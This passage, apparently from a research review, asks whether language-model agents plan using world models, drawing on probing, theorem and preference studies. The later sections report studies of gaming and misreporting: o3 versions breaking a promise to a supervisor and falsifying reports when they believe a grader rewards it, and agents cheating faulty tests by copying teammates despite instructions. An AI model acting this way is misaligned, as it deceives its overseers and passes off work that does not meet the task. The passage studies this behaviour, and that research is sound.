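Othello-GPT also gives a reason for caution about the linear probe's weak results in the grid study. Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT too, with error rates above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported a linear representation of the board. It appeared when researchers labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. GPT-OSS-20B might similarly represent the goal's position relative to the agent, which a probe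 for absolute coordinates could miss.

The Othello result is strong evidence that the model represents the board internally, but it isn't evidence of planning. The training moves were random, so predicting them didn't require the model to rank legal moves or work out who would win.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can pass the usual tests for an internal map even if its map is badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and room for 1,000 discs in each. A program that picks columns at random has no representation of the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

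They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, based on taxi records. Given a new start and destination, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a probe trained on its internal activations identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues added two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, a model with a coherent map should accept the same directions after either route. If the routes lead to different intersections, some directions may be possible after only one of them, and the model should accept those directions only after that route. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on the first test, where 1 is perfect. On the second, it identified only 20% of the directions that distinguished one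 place from another. A model trained on random walks did much better on the second test but scored only 0.50 on the first.

A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions included streets that had impossible orientations or passed over other streets. Adding errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain these streets.

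The incoherence had practical effects. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal ones, the share of trips it completed fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of its trips when half its turns were replaced, probably because it had seen far more unusual routes in training.

These detours matter because a planner has to predict the results of moves it would not normally make. A model that is accurate only along its usual routes can't reliably compare them with the alternatives. High accuracy on the model's own choices, such as the 97.3% on small grids, therefore doesn't show that it could predict where a rejected move would lead.

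The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests and coped when moves were forced on it, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both. Larger language models had similar problems with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used further training to test which internal representation a network relies on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well, and then trained it on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. Those examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's laws, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data. On similar tests, Othello models tended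 to group boards by their legal next moves rather than by the position of the discs. A probe can't show which of these a model relies on when both can be decoded from the same activations.

These results count against the assumption that accurate prediction always produces one coherent model. But most of the networks were small and trained on only one subject, so today's language models may still have one. The random-walk and random-game results also suggest that more varied training can help produce a coherent model.

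### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that succeeds at enough deep goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. The theorem requires a finite, fully visible environment in which every state can be reached from every other and transition probabilities never change. The agent must also always act the same way in the same situation. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or built.

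The proof rests on either-or bets. In the one about ten trips down the left road, the best agent switches from "more than" to "at most" where "at most" becomes the likelier result. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trips is

$$\Pr(X\le k)=\sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{n}{r}p^{r}(1-p)^{n-r}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $n=10$, this is 0.32 for $k=7$ and 0.62 for $k=8$, so the switch comes at $k=8$. The two bets require different first actions, so the agent's first action shows which bet it is pursuing. Subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of trips gives an estimate of 0.75.

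An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If it is guaranteed to succeed at least 40% as often as the best agent, it could switch at 7, 8 or 9, which gives estimates of 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85. More trips narrow this range. Each bet on $n$ trips is a chain of $2n+1$ sub-goals, so agents that can achieve deeper goals reveal more accurate models.

Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01, an agent that does 90% as well as the best one on goals up to depth 50 could misjudge that probability by about 0.02. It could treat the outcome as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, which is a serious gap if the outcome is an accident.

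Some of the assumptions are also unrealistic for language-model agents. One is that every state can be reached from every other, but the agent in the grid can't go back to having no key after picking one up, and an agent that sends an email can't return to the state before it was sent. Language models also usually choose with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to random choices, provided the agent succeeds more than half as often as the best one. It also shows that success on goals with only two alternative chains is enough.

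The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals due on their next step. If both roads at the fork reach the bakery equally often, either choice is optimal, whether that is 10% or 90% of the time, so an observer can't infer the success rate from the agent's choice. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to reach the target, not how likely that action is to succeed. An agent that always picks a sensible next command could work this way.

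The theorem is also compatible with the taxi model's incoherent map of Manhattan. Reaching one destination is a goal of depth one, however many turns it takes, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. The model would have to succeed at long chains of destinations and specified turns, including turns it would not normally take, to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Its failures after detours suggest that it could not do this.

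Even when the conditions hold, an agent could have a world model without planning with it, since a stored table of the right actions would also satisfy the theorem. In the theorem, an outside observer works out the world model from the agent's goal and actions, whereas an agent that plans uses a world model to work out how to reach its goal. Richens and colleagues can also recover the model that an agent itself relies on, but only by assuming that it has one and acts almost optimally according to it.

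Their experiment doesn't close this gap because its agents already planned with an explicit model, which they had learned from random exploration. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, and the average error in the probabilities it recovered fell from 0.17 to 0.03 as the agents gained experience and the researchers queried them with deeper goals. This confirms that the method can recover a model from an agent known to plan, but it can't identify which agents plan.

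## Whether agents choose according to the outcomes they expect

An agent can have an accurate model of its environment and still act out of habit. To test whether expected outcomes determine its choices, researchers have to change either what it expects an action to lead to ($\hat{P}$ in the planning formula) or how much it values the result ($V$), and see whether it then acts differently. Other kinds of evidence are easier to collect but weaker.

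A model's stated goal is weak evidence of why it acted, because its words and actions can have separate causes. Agents in safety tests and real incidents have explained misconduct as a means to an end. A planner would explain it that way, but so would a character in a story. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such reasoning often does not correspond clearly to the final action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three cases in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked.

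An action can also succeed for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game but learned to run to the right instead, which worked as long as the coin was on the right. Consistent preferences about outcomes also don't show that an agent acts on those preferences. An agent might rank the bakery above the café whenever it is asked, yet still take its usual road regardless of where it leads.

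### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's responses. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. These usually coincide, so its behaviour doesn't show which it has learned.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

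$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first copy, which believes that the grader prefers list comprehensions, uses them. $p_2$ is how often the second copy, which believes that the grader prefers loops, uses list comprehensions. Each term is the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model uses list comprehensions more often when it believes that the grader prefers them.

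The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve a prompt, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. The documents also never showed an AI acting on anyone's preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers needed an opposing party because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too.

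They tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to any authority in the documents.

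In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

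The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, each to please a different party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version siding slightly with the grader. Using the same method, the researchers also found that training a model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

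This is good evidence that the late version's choices depend on what it expects the grader to reward, but weaker evidence that the model weighs outcomes, because a learned rule such as "do what the grader likes" would produce the same switch without any prediction of a score. The experiment did not vary the size or likelihood of the reward, both of which should affect the choices of an agent that uses the planning formula. The results also come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable measurements.

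### Ranking outcomes and valuing the means to them

Research on the value side of the formula mostly begins by asking models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then looked for numbers that would explain all of a model's choices. In their model, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

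$$\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The function $\Phi$ converts $d$ into a probability. If the average utility is 2 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time.

Utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Their utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, which it must equal under the planning formula.

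Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations for the outcomes they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, if one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%, a model that values the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0 should value the starts at 7 and 2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better than smaller models' did, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

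The preferences therefore reflect how events usually lead to one another. But a model-free agent also stores high values for situations that usually end well, and human writing often praises such situations directly, so the result doesn't show that the model predicts where a situation will lead when it chooses.

In a third test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking extends beyond forced choices, but a model could choose a painting in both tests because it is famous, and its answer has no effect on the painting.

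Critics question whether the preferences are stable. *Utility Engineering* required models to answer A or B. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that this requirement can make models appear to rank countries, and that the answers depend largely on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

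*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome improves. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that values an outcome should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not always increase with model size.

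The criterion is strict, because one reversed answer out of 20 can make a whole sequence fail. The failures still matter for planning, because an agent can't reliably pursue the better of two outcomes if improving one may make the agent less likely to choose it. Reasoning improves the results, which suggests that models make some of these comparisons better when they write them out.

Preferences that change between settings are less of a problem for the claim that agents plan. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that measures how favourably a model rates a task. The probe gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character. This counts against the model having a single fixed set of values. A planner can still take its values from the role it is playing, provided those values determine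 its choices while it plays that role.

### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

The closest existing equivalent of the devaluation test found almost no effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

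A panel of other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the researchers added a direct appeal for effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better work and the judges were able to recognise it.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Many low-ranked outcomes were also good in themselves, such as saving lives in a particular country, so a planner might have worked as hard for them as for the preferred ones. But the models also did no better work when offered a preferred outcome than when offered none, which is hard to explain if they were working towards those outcomes. Their work did get worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, but developers had probably trained them to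 avoid the causes used, so this may be a learned reaction to the subject.

Models' preferences may matter more when the choice is between tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, and more capable models had more coherent preferences. The preferences therefore affect real choices, but they could come from a learned aversion to a kind of task, without the model predicting what doing the task would involve.

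### Acting on available knowledge

A model might also represent the right outcome and fail to use what it knows to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its abilities that an agent puts to use:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

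$\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]$ is the agent's average result, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average result of acting at random, and the maximum is what an agent with the same abilities could achieve by using them fully. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, and full use of the agent's measuring ability would give 18 cm. If the agent builds a 16.5 cm tower, its score is 0.5. A weak agent can score 1 by fully using the ability it has.

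The measurements in this task are noisy, so a model needs several to estimate a block's height well. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of one block, then used its typical errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower.

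Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score somewhat, but not to the full level. The tests, run in March and April 2025, left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions. The goal-directedness score doesn't establish how a model chooses, because a model acting from well-trained habit could score 1, while one that weighed the goal against a learned preference for short answers would score less.

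Okcu and colleagues examined single choices more directly, using a text grid with a locked door like those of Arghal and colleagues. They estimated GPT-OSS-20B's belief $\hat{q}$ about its situation with probes, and the value $g$ it gave each state from its past choices. They then calculated how much value its action $a$ gave up compared with the best available action:

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat{q}}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat{q}}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

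where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after reasoning. The actions therefore became more consistent with the estimated beliefs and values, even though the probes read the agent's location less accurately after reasoning.

The evidence is partly circular because the values were fitted to the agent's own choices. Those values also predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning. An intervention in the same study is more informative. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's forced choice followed the inserted text. Editing the model's activations had much less influence. The text a model writes can therefore determine its move, but the insertions replaced whole passages, so they don't show whether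 a predicted outcome or something else in the text was responsible.

### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

Experiments on groups of agents provide the strongest evidence for imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid told them not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below come from several experiments, so small differences between the figures mean little.

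| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No earlier work | 6% |
| No earlier work, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Honest work from six teammates, all of which failed the faulty test | 14% |
| A teammate's cheat, without a label or a statement about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
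| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The best choice for an agent that weighs outcomes depends on its goals. If it cared most about following the instructions, it should have reported the faulty test whatever its teammates did. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but an agent following a firm rule against cheating would have done the same.

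An agent that wanted acceptance had a reason to cheat even after a rejection, because honest code was certain to fail. Suppose a cheat had a 30% chance of being accepted, acceptance was worth 1, and a rejected cheat incurred a penalty of 0.2. Cheating would then have an expected value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0 for honest code. So even if rejection did little to prevent further cheating, that doesn't by itself show that agents ignored consequences.

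Two of the results even support the view that agents weigh outcomes. When there was nothing to copy, the statement about acceptance greatly increased cheating, and seeing honest teammates fail increased it to a lesser extent. Both gave the agent information about what would happen to its work.

The unlabelled cheat is harder to explain this way. Every agent could run the visible tests to see which code passed, so the record added little information about results. Yet about two thirds of agents cheated after seeing it. Agents also copied an accepted cheat slightly more often when it was presented as a teammate's (84 of 84 cases) than when the identical code was presented as their own earlier attempt (72). The method and its past result were the same, so only the source could explain the difference.

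Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and also learn a working method from the record, and both seem to contribute. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated despite a warning. The warning mostly repeated the instructions, so it probably worked by drawing attention to the rule.

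The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident and suggests another explanation, that agents may adopt others' misconduct because it justifies what they were already doing. This could explain why only some agents joined in, but not the differences in the table, because Vaid controlled what each group saw. Copying can also be a sensible way to get a good result, so an experiment can separate it from planning only if the copied action leads to the worse outcome.

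### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

Such a test could reuse the numbers from the fork in the road but replace the names with invented ones, so that the agent can't rely on familiar stories, as GPT-OSS-20B may have done when it fetched useless keys. The command "velk" delivers a copper token 80% of the time, and "oran" delivers a tin token 90% of the time. Copper is worth 10 points and tin 6, so velk earns 8 points on average and oran 5.4. The agent practises until it reliably chooses velk.

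Researchers then train copies of the agent on documents about the price of copper, using the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy learns that copper is now worth 8, another that it is now worth 5, and a third that it is still worth 10. The documents don't cover the commands or anybody's choices. In the test, each copy chooses a command without seeing what it delivers, so it can't learn from the result. For half the agents, the researchers swap the names of the two commands from the start, in case a copy is biased against one of the words.

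The two price cuts distinguish planning from a simpler rule. At a copper price of 8, velk is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is still more than oran. At 5, velk is worth 4, which is less than oran. The two are worth the same at a copper price of 6.75, so a planner should switch from velk to oran only after the larger cut.

In another condition, the agent also sees a record of teammates choosing velk before the price changed. The record contains no information about current outcomes, so a planner should ignore it.

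| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps choosing velk at a price of 5 | It acts from habit, if it can recall the price and what each command delivers |
| It abandons velk at 8 as well as at 5 | It connects the command with copper, but probably avoids anything that has lost value |
| It keeps velk at 8 and switches at 5 | It combines probability with value, as the planning formula requires |
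| It switches at 5, but returns to velk when it sees the old record | It can use expected outcomes, but its teammates' example overrides them |
| It switches correctly only when it can reason in writing | It makes the comparison in its text |

An agent that doesn't switch may have failed to recall the new price. Højmark and colleagues found that models could state an implanted fact when asked and still not recall it during a task. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with the new price in the prompt. If the agent switches only then, it can use the price but did not recall it in the first test. If it still chooses velk, poor recall does not explain the choice.

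If the agent switched correctly, researchers would also need a follow-up test to find out where the comparison takes place. They could change the price in the agent's written reasoning from 5 to 8 and see whether the agent goes back to velk. If the agent writes no reasoning, they could intervene on its activations instead.
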